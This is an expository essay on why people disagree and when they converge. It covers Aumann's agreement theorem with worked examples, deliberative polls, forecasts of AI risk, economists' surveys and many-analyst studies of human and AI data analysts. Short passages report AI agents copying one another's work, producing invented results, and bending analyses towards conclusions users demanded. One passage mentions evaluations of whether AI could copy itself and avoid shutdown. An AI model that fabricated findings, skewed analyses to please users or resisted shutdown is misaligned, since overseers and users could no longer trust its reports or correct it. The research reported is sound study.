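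Some of this may be reasonable caution rather than bias. Someone with good evidence that handgun bans fail has a reason to look twice at a table that seems to show the opposite. But the participants only had to say what the table showed, and one side often got that wrong. Their disagreement about the table was not reasonable in Rawls's sense, and it did not result from a difference in values. More skill would help only people who also applied it to conclusions they liked.

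### A long weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls are meant to improve the conditions of discussion as well as the information people have. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in moderated small groups, let them question experts from different sides, and then survey them again. In September 2019, the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a deliberative poll called *America in One Room*. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment over a long weekend. A control group answered the same questions but did not attend.

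On many proposals where the parties began far apart, the participants moved closer together. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants also came to feel more warmly towards the other party. The researchers reported these results in a 2021 paper, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

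These shifts are far too large to fit the view that party loyalty fixes people's opinions. But they show agreement on policies, which people can reach for several reasons. A Democrat who stopped supporting the bond might have changed her beliefs about the facts, for example by learning what it would cost. Her values might have changed, so that she cared less about inequality. Or she might have wanted to get on with the Republicans at her table. The organisers also gave everyone the same briefing material, which may have led them to agree. Balance in the material reduces that worry but doesn't remove it, because somebody had to decide what counted as balanced.

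Fishkin and a different group of colleagues followed up with the participants about a year later, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). They found that participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, and attributed this to a lasting increase in political engagement. This is good evidence that the weekend still had some effect, but weaker evidence that the two parties' supporters still agreed about the bond, since people can become more engaged in politics without staying close to their opponents' views.

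### An AI that drafts the agreement

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study in which a language model took the place of the moderator. It involved 5,734 participants in Britain, mostly in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The model then drafted several statements that the group might endorse. The system predicted how each member would rank them and selected the one with the best overall support. The members criticised that statement, and the model revised it.

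Participants rated the model's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and preferred them 56% of the time. Their own opinions also shifted, with agreement within groups rising by about 8 percentage points on average, roughly as if 4 people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly divided question. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

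The preference for the model's statements shows agreement on wording. A system that selects statements for their predicted popularity might succeed by choosing vague ones, as the delegates in Cairo did by leaving "reproductive rights" undefined. The statements' high ratings for clarity count against this, but a clear statement can list both sides' concerns without ranking them. The 8-point shift is better evidence because it shows agreement in people's own views on policy, but it is much smaller than the largest changes in Texas. The researchers measured it at the end of the discussion, so it may have faded within a week.

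Neither experiment shows that people came to agree on ends. Two people may endorse a statement that the voting age should fall if schools teach more about politics, one because she values equality and the other because he expects better-informed voters. To detect a change in ends, researchers would have to ask the question that separates A from C: if everyone accepts that the law will eliminate 4 jobs, how much extra pay would make up for the loss?

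## When reasoners who share evidence must agree

The voters in Texas had only one weekend, and some of them may have wanted to please the people at their table. Mathematicians and economists have worked out what would happen without such limits by studying Bayesian agents, idealised reasoners that give a probability to every possible state of the world. The probabilities an agent starts with are its prior. When it learns something, it rules out the states that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives its posterior.

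In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two such agents cannot knowingly differ about the probability of an event if they have a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any private evidence. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither knows what the other has seen.

In his illustration, two people, here called Ann and Ben, have a coin of unknown bias and treat every bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads, so she puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how often the other tossed. Three heads and a tail would also lead Ann to say 2/3, so Ben couldn't tell whether her number came from one toss or four. Aumann's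 theorem implies that if they keep revising and announcing their numbers, they will still end up with the same number.

### The theorem

Let p be the common prior and E an event. Each agent's information divides the possible states into groups called cells, which together form the agent's information partition. Ann learns which of her cells contains the true state but can't tell the states within it apart. If her cell is C, her posterior for E is p(E and C)/p(C), the share of the cell's probability that falls inside E.

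Something is common knowledge if Ann and Ben both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem is that if it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for E is q₁ and Ben's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

The proof starts from the fact that if both posteriors are common knowledge, the true state belongs to some set S made up of whole cells of Ann's partition and also of whole cells of Ben's. Everywhere in S, Ann's posterior is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Since E takes up a share q₁ of each of Ann's cells in S, it takes up a share q₁ of S. The same reasoning with Ben's cells gives a share of q₂. Both are the share of S that E takes up, so q₁ equals q₂.

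### A conversation about nine states

Suppose there are nine equally likely states. Ann learns only which of the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and Ben learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each assigns a probability to the event that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1. Ann knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so her posterior is 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2. They take turns announcing their posteriors.

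| Announcement | States it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

Before either speaks, Ben knows that Ann will say 1/3, because she would say it in both of the cells he thinks she might be in, and Ann knows that he will say 1/2. So each knows the other's posterior, yet the two posteriors differ. They aren't common knowledge, because Ben thinks the state might be 4, and in that state Ann wouldn't know whether he was about to say 1/2 or 0. If the state were 4, she would learn from his answer of 1/2 that the event had happened, and would no longer say 1/3. When she repeats 1/3, he learns that the state isn't 4.

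Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the agents have a common prior and their information partitions have finitely many cells. They also showed that two agents can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for arbitrarily many rounds before agreeing at the last step. The agents are making progress during those rounds, though a listener might think they were being stubborn.

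The number they settle on isn't always the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin, Ben sees another, and they compare their probabilities that the coins match. Each says 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although together they have enough evidence to know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that cases like this are rare. If both coins were even slightly biased towards heads, Ann's number would depend on which side she saw, so Ben could infer how her coin landed and whether it matched his.

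*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition, called rectangle substitutes, under which agents who reach agreement also come close to the answer they would get by pooling their information. Roughly, each agent's information must become less useful as more of the other's becomes available. The two coins are the opposite case, since knowing one is useless without knowing the other.

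### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that the conversation need not be absurdly long. He had first suspected that it might have to be, which would explain why honest and rational people disagree. For two agents to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, 1/(δε²) messages are enough, up to a constant factor, and each message can be as short as two bits. About 1,000 messages, times that constant, are enough to come within 10 percentage points with 90% probability. This number doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

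The agents' calculations are much harder than their communication. Aaronson also describes a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion for the same precision. He says the procedure isn't practical, though he expects considerable improvements.

He also gives an example of how different this would be from a human conversation. Ben thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann tells him she thinks it is 90%. Most people in her position would be pleased to move a friend to 15%. But if both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Ben now has her estimate as well as his own evidence, so he is better informed than she was. If she expected him to give a lower estimate, she should already have lowered her own.

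### Different priors

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) summarises a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about agents who have different priors but keep seeing the same evidence. If the agents agree about which events have zero probability, their predictions of future evidence eventually merge. For example, Ann might start out as confident of heads as if she had seen 8 heads in 10 tosses of a coin, and Ben as if he had seen 2. Their estimates of the chance of heads are then 60 percentage points apart. After they both watch 990 tosses, the gap is 0.6 points, whatever the results were. But if Ben had started out giving zero probability to every possibility except a fair coin, he would still put the chance of heads at 50% after 990 heads in a row.

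People can predict the same evidence and still disagree about what it means. Suppose many trials test a drug, and Ann and Ben both start with even odds that it works. Ann is almost sure that 70% of the trials will succeed if the drug works and 30% if it doesn't. Ben is almost sure that the figures are 80% and 30%. The success rate settles at 70%. Both now expect 70% of future trials to succeed, and Ann concludes that the drug works.

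Ben expected neither result, so he has to compare two unlikely explanations. Suppose he had thought a 70% success rate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing if the drug works, and a 9 in 1,000 chance if it doesn't, because researchers might be hiding failures. He ends up only 10% confident that the drug works, and more trials with the same success rate won't change his mind. He would still be at 10% if both chances were a thousand times smaller, because only their ratio matters.

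Acemoglu and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement of this kind is possible however small the agents' doubts about how to read the evidence, even if they agree about which rates are most likely. In one standard case, whether tiny doubts can cause it depends on how quickly the agents' probabilities fall as rates become more surprising. If they fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, tiny doubts can keep the agents from agreeing. If they fall as fast as in a normal distribution, the disagreement shrinks to nothing as the doubts do. Two agents can also nearly agree for a long time and then diverge again.

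Such doubts can be sensible. In one of the paper's examples, a university president has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. She is impressed by a candidate with three papers in it and would be more impressed by five. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

The same evidence can even make people who agreed start to disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a bank is failing, and then the finance minister announces that it is sound. Ann thinks ministers are four times as likely to say this about a sound bank as about a failing one, so she lowers her estimate to 20%. Ben thinks ministers seldom mention a bank unless it is failing. He considers the announcement four times as likely if the bank is failing, so he raises his estimate to 80%. This is rational polarisation, because both have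 applied the rules of probability correctly, unlike the people who misread the handgun table in Kahan's experiment.

With a common prior, Ann and Ben would have started with the same view of ministers. Aaronson points out that a common prior includes shared probabilities for every way of weighing evidence, so assuming one rules out many of the usual explanations for disagreement. It therefore matters a lot whether rational agents could have different priors. According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always had the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson adds that if Ann blames their different priors on her kindergarten teacher, then she and Ben had the same prior before kindergarten, and the teacher's influence is just part of her evidence. If she blames her genes, she has to ask how far to trust an opinion she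 would have rejected if her genes were different.

That seems a good reason for Ann to be less confident, but it doesn't settle which prior she should adopt, since Ben's genes are just as accidental as hers. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that Gul questioned whether a common prior makes sense for people who could not have held one before getting their private information.

### Facts and final values

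The theorem could bring advisers A and B to the same estimate of how many jobs the wage law would eliminate. But adviser C gives those jobs double weight, and that weight isn't a probability. When A learns that C uses it, he learns something about C. He gets evidence about how much a lost job matters only if there is a fact about this that C might have noticed.

A moral realist thinks there may be such a fact. She could give a probability to the claim that C's weight is correct, and Aumann's theorem would then apply to that claim. However, A and C would need the same prior probabilities for moral claims and for what counts as evidence about them, and they may disagree about those priors. Even if they shared them, the theorem would give them only a shared belief, and on Hume's view of motivation they could still want different things.

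Aaronson mentions that claims about beauty or morality may be inherently ambiguous, and notes that a common prior would give shared probabilities to each way of reading them. This would help two advisers agree if they mean different things by "fair", but not if they mean the same thing by "cruel" and differ only in how much they mind cruelty.

Some researchers have extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. But a reward function defines "best" before they start talking, whereas A and C have no shared standard for judging actions.

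### Eight weeks on AI risk

Whether AI will destroy humanity is a question of fact, so the theorem covers it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved these 11.

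For eight weeks the sceptics and concerned participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated, at the start and the end, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

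| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Bayesians with a common prior would have ended with the same forecast. Even the small change in forecasts here owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI after the release of the language model GPT-4.

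Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement, because each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that events by 2030 would settle and that might change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

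The two sides disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The median probability given to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

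Much of the remaining gap seems to come from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. The concerned also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A Bayesian would call these different priors and different ways of reading evidence, so the result doesn't count against the theorem. It does suggest that able people can fail to meet the theorem's conditions even on a question of fact.

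Less flattering explanations are possible. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on the Institute's earlier forecasting tournament, in which four months of discussion also moved neither side much. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when the events were too far off for the result to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, which fits that explanation.

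Trust may also have mattered. Aumann says that posteriors become common knowledge if people tell each other their numbers and trust each other. In the 2023 project, each side said that its forecasts would depend heavily on whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects respect for the peers' reasoning than a wish to conform. But people who treat their friends' opinions as evidence and mostly discount their opponents' will not behave like Ann and Ben.

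One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the concerned experts should have taken their failure to persuade such good forecasters as a strong sign that their argument was weak. Perhaps they should have given it some weight, but most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions resolved within two years. The sceptics could equally have taken the experts' worry as a sign that their own estimate of 0.1% was too low.

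Some of the disagreement might make little practical difference. One sceptic wrote that the same policies were warranted whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how often discussion fails. Scholars who work with their critics seem to do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported, and few of the scholars abandoned their original theory. But some had run studies with their opponents and learned when each side's theory held, whereas nobody in 2023 could test claims about 2100 by experiment.

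## How far evidence settles economic questions

Economists can check many of their predictions because governments keep changing taxes and wage laws, and statisticians record what happens afterwards. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman 1966), an essay from 1953, the economist Milton Friedman argued that research of this kind could settle most disputes about economic policy. He thought that disinterested citizens of Western countries disagreed mainly because they predicted different consequences from the same policy, rather than because their basic values differed.

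Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty by raising low pay, and opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. He thought better economics could in principle show who was right, whereas people could ultimately only fight about basic values. He accepted that two people might foresee the same effects and still disagree about a law, as advisers A and C did, but he thought this was less common and said that his claim could be tested empirically.

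He also warned that experts and laymen are tempted to shape their predictions to suit their values. This makes the claim harder to test, because a difference in values alone might lead two people to sincerely make different predictions.

### What economists disagree about

*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey of specialists at 40 leading American research universities. Replies came from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. The economists rated policy proposals on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor" and gave their best estimates of quantities that seemed relevant, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. They also answered questions about their values, including their views on redistributing income.

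At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax. Opinions on a typical proposal were about as spread out as if they had been distributed evenly along the scale. Their estimates varied too. The median labour economist thought that a 10% rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from no reduction to 3%. But the economists' policy views were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates. Similarly, Fuchs had earlier found that 50 leading health economists agreed much more about what determines people's health than about health policy.

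These results count against Friedman, though not decisively. Fuchs and his co-authors chose which estimates to ask about. An economist might oppose a minimum wage because she expects employers to cut back on training, which a question about teenage jobs would not measure. She might also say she dislikes redistribution because she predicts it will discourage work, so her answer to a question about values would partly be a forecast. On the other hand, if economists bend their estimates to suit their values, some of the disagreement about estimates is about values.

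The specialists were also overconfident. For each quantity, they gave a range that they were 95% confident contained the right figure. For most questions, a large proportion of these ranges left out the average of their colleagues' best estimates.

*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013), a better-known study, seems to show much more agreement. Since 2011 the University of Chicago's business school has regularly asked a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about economic issues. The study analysed the answers to 80 of these questions. Only 6% of answers opposed the consensus, and on 32 questions nobody opposed it. This measure understates disagreement because it doesn't count "uncertain" answers as opposition. On a stricter measure, 30% of answers differed from the most common one.

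Economists agreed most on questions with a large academic literature. On those questions, they were 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain and 8 points less likely to reject the consensus than on questions nobody had studied. The most divisive statement was that cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports of manufactured goods. There was little research on this, and no obvious reason for left and right to disagree. Gordon and Dahl also looked for liberal and conservative camps among the economists and found none.

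That is roughly what Friedman would have expected, since on his view the economists who read the evidence come to agree as it accumulates. But a large literature also means that economists read the same papers, so they could come to agree on a mistake.

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalysed the panel's answers to nearly 200 questions and found that opinions lined up along a single scale, from support for free markets to support for government intervention. Opinions can line up this way without splitting into camps, just as people differ in height without dividing into the tall and the short. Economists who favoured school vouchers, for example, were also more likely to think that laws against reselling tickets hurt consumers. Economists with Republican ties tended towards the free-market end, as did those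 who worked at Chicago, Stanford or Yale. Where they had trained made no clear difference, but economists who had written papers with many of the same colleagues tended to have similar positions.

The scale explained only 10–12% of the variation in answers, but no scale explained that much in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. The scale need not reflect values, because the belief that government intervention is usually inefficient is about how the world works. Economists at opposite ends of the scale may have started with different priors, in the sense used in Aumann's theorem.

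Van Gunten and colleagues also doubted that anyone could measure consensus from this panel, because the result depends on what the organisers ask. Some questions, such as whether the gold standard has disadvantages, were very easy for mainstream economists. The harder questions help explain why Fuchs found so much more disagreement. An overwhelming majority of the panel agreed that the American stimulus programme of 2009 had reduced unemployment, but were more divided about whether its benefits exceeded its costs. To answer the second question, an economist has to forecast the programme's later effects and decide how much a job is worth.

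Repeated surveys can show whether economists' views change. Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra-Perez recently asked more than 1,400 members of the American Economic Association questions from earlier surveys. FEE, an organisation that promotes free markets, sees clear trends in the answers over three decades. These trends don't prove that any economist changed her mind. As Gordon and Dahl point out, a consensus can also shift because older economists retire and younger ones, who rely on newer evidence, replace them.

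### The same data in many hands

Economists who answer a survey have read different things and have different questions in mind. A stricter test of how far evidence settles a question is to give many researchers the same question and data.

In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported asking 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that the estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

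Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers recorded each team's choices, but according to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. The variation doesn't seem to have come from wishful thinking, because in both studies the analysts' prior beliefs had little connection with their results.

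Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study in finance, in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about the quality of a market. They called the variation between teams "nonstandard error" and found that it was about as large as the standard error, which measures how far an estimate might be off because the data are only a sample. A reader who sees only one team's paper cannot detect the nonstandard error.

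More data reliably reduces sampling error but may not settle disagreements about how to analyze the data. Four times as many observations will usually halve a standard error. But two research teams that disagree about which players to leave out can go on disagreeing however many matches they study.

### AI analysts

The finance study took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. AI agents can now repeat this kind of study in hours, so researchers can also test whether one AI model reaches the same conclusion each time it runs the analysis.

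Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six language models 12 years of records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They asked each model to write a program to calculate how often departments reappointed people, and whether this was related to the number of appointments they made. They ran every combination of model and settings ten times, for 480 runs in all. Most runs found no significant relationship, but the estimates varied in size and direction, and identical settings could produce different results. Most of the variation came from how the models prepared the data, such as what they did with missing names. The instructions didn't cover these decisions, so more detailed instructions would probably have reduced the disagreement.

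In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) removed one source of disagreement by telling every AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. They used four language models from 2025 and three datasets: the football data, data from an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and a long-running American election survey, which they used to study television news and political views. A separate AI auditor checked each of the 4,946 runs for invented results and serious errors of method.

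About a third of the runs failed the check. The failure rate was 48% for the weakest model, Qwen3 Coder, and 18% for the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that more capable analysts make fewer of the errors that cause disagreement. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient with runs by the same model. Even the runs that passed disagreed widely, including about the direction of the effect in the election data.

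Bertran and colleagues also varied the analysts' instructions. They gave one group neutral instructions, told another that the hypothesis was probably false, and told a third that it was probably true. They told two more groups to search for the analysis that supported it most strongly, telling one of them that the user didn't care how. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher in this last group than in the group told it was probably false, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming data.

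One side had orders to reach a particular conclusion, so that gap doesn't measure honest disagreement. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs in the most extreme group and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. There was only a modest difference between analysts who merely expected the hypothesis to be false and those who expected it to be true. So two equally able AI advisers might reach similar conclusions if one was hopeful and the other doubtful, but very different ones if their users demanded opposite answers.

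### Did trading volume rise or fall?

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design of the finance study with 150 AI agents, all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The agents analysed about 7 billion records of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. Each agent worked alone and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. In trial runs without strict isolation, some agents had found and copied one another's work.

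The last column of the table shows how much of the variation between agents one analytic choice can explain.

| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Width of the middle half of estimates | Most influential choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 points | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.2% | 0.4 points | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
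| Realised spread | +4.8% | 5.3 points | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% | 10.7 points | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | +3.1% | 0.5 points | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.3% | 10.3 points | Which measure to use | 62% |

The quoted spread is the gap between the best prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell. A single choice of method explains 88% of the variation in agents' estimates for it, but those estimates varied very little. For trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and counting shares explains 95% of the variation, and it also changes whether agents found a rise or a fall. Agents who used dollars typically found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, and those who counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%.

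Two analysts can look at the same trades, disagree about whether volume rose, and both be right, simply because the question didn't say whether "volume" meant shares or dollars. Suppose that in one year people trade 100 million shares at $200 each, for a total of $20 billion. The next year they trade 95.4 million shares, 4.6% fewer, but the price has risen to $222.40, so the total is about $21.2 billion, 6.1% more.

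Knowing why someone asked how much trading took place might help general intelligences choose between measuring it in shares and in dollars, but better data could not. An exchange that charges a fee for each share it handles would want to count shares. An investor who wonders whether the market could absorb a $50 million sale would care more about dollars.

Careful thought might be enough to settle the disagreement in the efficiency row. Some agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which is positive if price rises tend to follow rises and negative if falls tend to follow rises. In a perfectly efficient market it would be close to zero, because past prices would not help predict the next move. If the figure goes from −0.2 to −0.1, it has risen, but its absolute value, which ignores the minus sign, has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. Agents who used absolute values typically found a rise of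 1.6% a year, while agents who kept the sign typically found a fall of 0.6%. Predictability depends on the distance from zero, which is a good argument for using the absolute value, and an agent that kept the sign could accept this argument without new data.

### Agreement by copying

Gao and Xiao then tested whether discussion would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Each agent first received written criticism from AI reviewers and revised its work. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of estimates hardly changed because agents moved away from the typical answer at least as often as towards it.

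Next, the agents read the five highest-rated reports. Within the measures that agents converged on, the spread of estimates fell by 80–99%. But the agents seem to have copied the reports rather than been persuaded by them. Of the agents who had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most agents who switched should have switched in the same direction. If they did copy, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence in the reports.

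Some agents agreed out of habit, even before they saw one another's work. On market efficiency, every agent running on Opus used one type of measure, while 87% of those running on Sonnet used another. All 150 agents estimated a trend over time with the same basic statistical method. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier study did, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain the difference.

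Habits of this kind can make a doubtful answer look settled. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. Someone who consulted only these agents would have heard almost unanimously that volume was falling, and might never have learned that it was rising in dollars. On the quoted spread, however, agents from both companies found the same typical fall of 6.2% a year. There was little doubt about what to measure, so that agreement probably reflects the market itself.

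### What more data would change

No amount of data would settle the disagreement about volume, because more records would shrink the agents' standard errors and make them more confident without bringing their estimates closer together. The agents already had 7 billion records, and their standard errors were often small. On four of the six questions, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than three times a typical agent's standard error.

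Data can do much more to settle how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates. If one economist estimates that a law eliminated 0% of teenage jobs and another estimates 3%, they can't both be right, and new laws in different places should help show which figure is closer. But Friedman noted that economists can rarely run controlled experiments, so they are slow to reach consensus and refuted theories tend to return.

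Sometimes economists need better methods more than they need new data. Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that listed and ran the defensible ways to analyse ten published studies, mostly on business and finance. The agents reproduced all the original results. In one study of a change that reached different places at different times, the published effect came entirely from comparisons with places where the change had already happened. When the agents left those comparisons out, 78% of the 108 alternative analyses found an effect in the opposite direction, though only one of these was statistically significant. Economists who understand this problem can agree, without new data, that the published estimate is unreliable.

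An AI model from another company repeated the whole exercise and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements were about which test of statistical significance to use. Gao and Xiao also compared the two models' ratings of individual choices. The models agreed on 74% of the choices about how to calculate an estimate but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include.

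Choosing a measure can also involve values, which is a problem for Friedman's own example. He treated the claim that a minimum wage reduces poverty as a prediction that research could test. Suppose a law lifts 30 workers over the poverty line, each from $500 below it, but causes 5 people who were already poor to lose their jobs, leaving each of them $10,000 further below the line. The number of poor people falls by 30. But the total amount by which poor people fall short of the line rises by $35,000, because the first group's shortfall falls by $15,000 and the second group's rises by $50,000. Two economists could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the law reduced poverty, because one cares more about how many people are poor and the other about how poor they are.

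## What human moral disagreement shows

Two economists who agree on every figure but disagree about whether a law reduced poverty have a moral disagreement. Moral disagreements are common within and between societies, and some philosophers think they are evidence that there are no moral facts. John Mackie gave the best-known version of this argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

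Mackie accepted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he argued that scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. For example, in a passage quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*, he thought people mostly approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If so, a historian can explain why one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it without supposing that either has discovered a moral fact about marriage.

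Mackie asked what best explains moral disagreement, just as Williams asked what best explains agreement. If Mackie was right that moral disagreement comes from different ways of life, people who live differently would tend to keep different moral views, however much science they learned.

### When a disagreement is fundamental

The usual reply is that many moral disputes rest on different factual beliefs. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murder, just as advisers A and B disagreed about lost jobs. Two societies may also apply the same principle in different conditions. Suppose polygamy protects widows in a society that has lost many men in war, but serves only rich husbands in another. Both societies could believe that marriage customs should protect women and still disagree about polygamy.

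Self-interest explains some of the remaining disagreement, because people resist moral views that condemn the way they live. Parfit suggested that even philosophers have had little time to agree, since religion constrained moral reasoning for most of history.

A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would remain after all such causes were removed. Both sides would have to be judging the same act with the same relevant factual beliefs, and neither could be reasoning badly or protecting its own interests. Adviser C fits this description once she has counted every effect of a lost job, but she is invented, and real cases are much harder to identify.

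The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought he had found a moral disagreement between the Hopi of Arizona and white Americans that did not come from different factual beliefs. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he reported that Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not object, though many white Americans would have called it cruel. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference and didn't find one. The Hopi did not think birds were incapable of feeling pain, and they seemed to regard animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes to animal suffering.

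John Doris and Alexandra Plakias discuss this case in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008) and think the disagreement may well be fundamental. Michele Moody-Adams had objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that Brandt could not show that the two groups were judging the same act. People understand an act in light of many other beliefs, such as what animals are for or what children learn from play, and an outsider may miss some of these. She also doubted that a whole culture has a single moral view.

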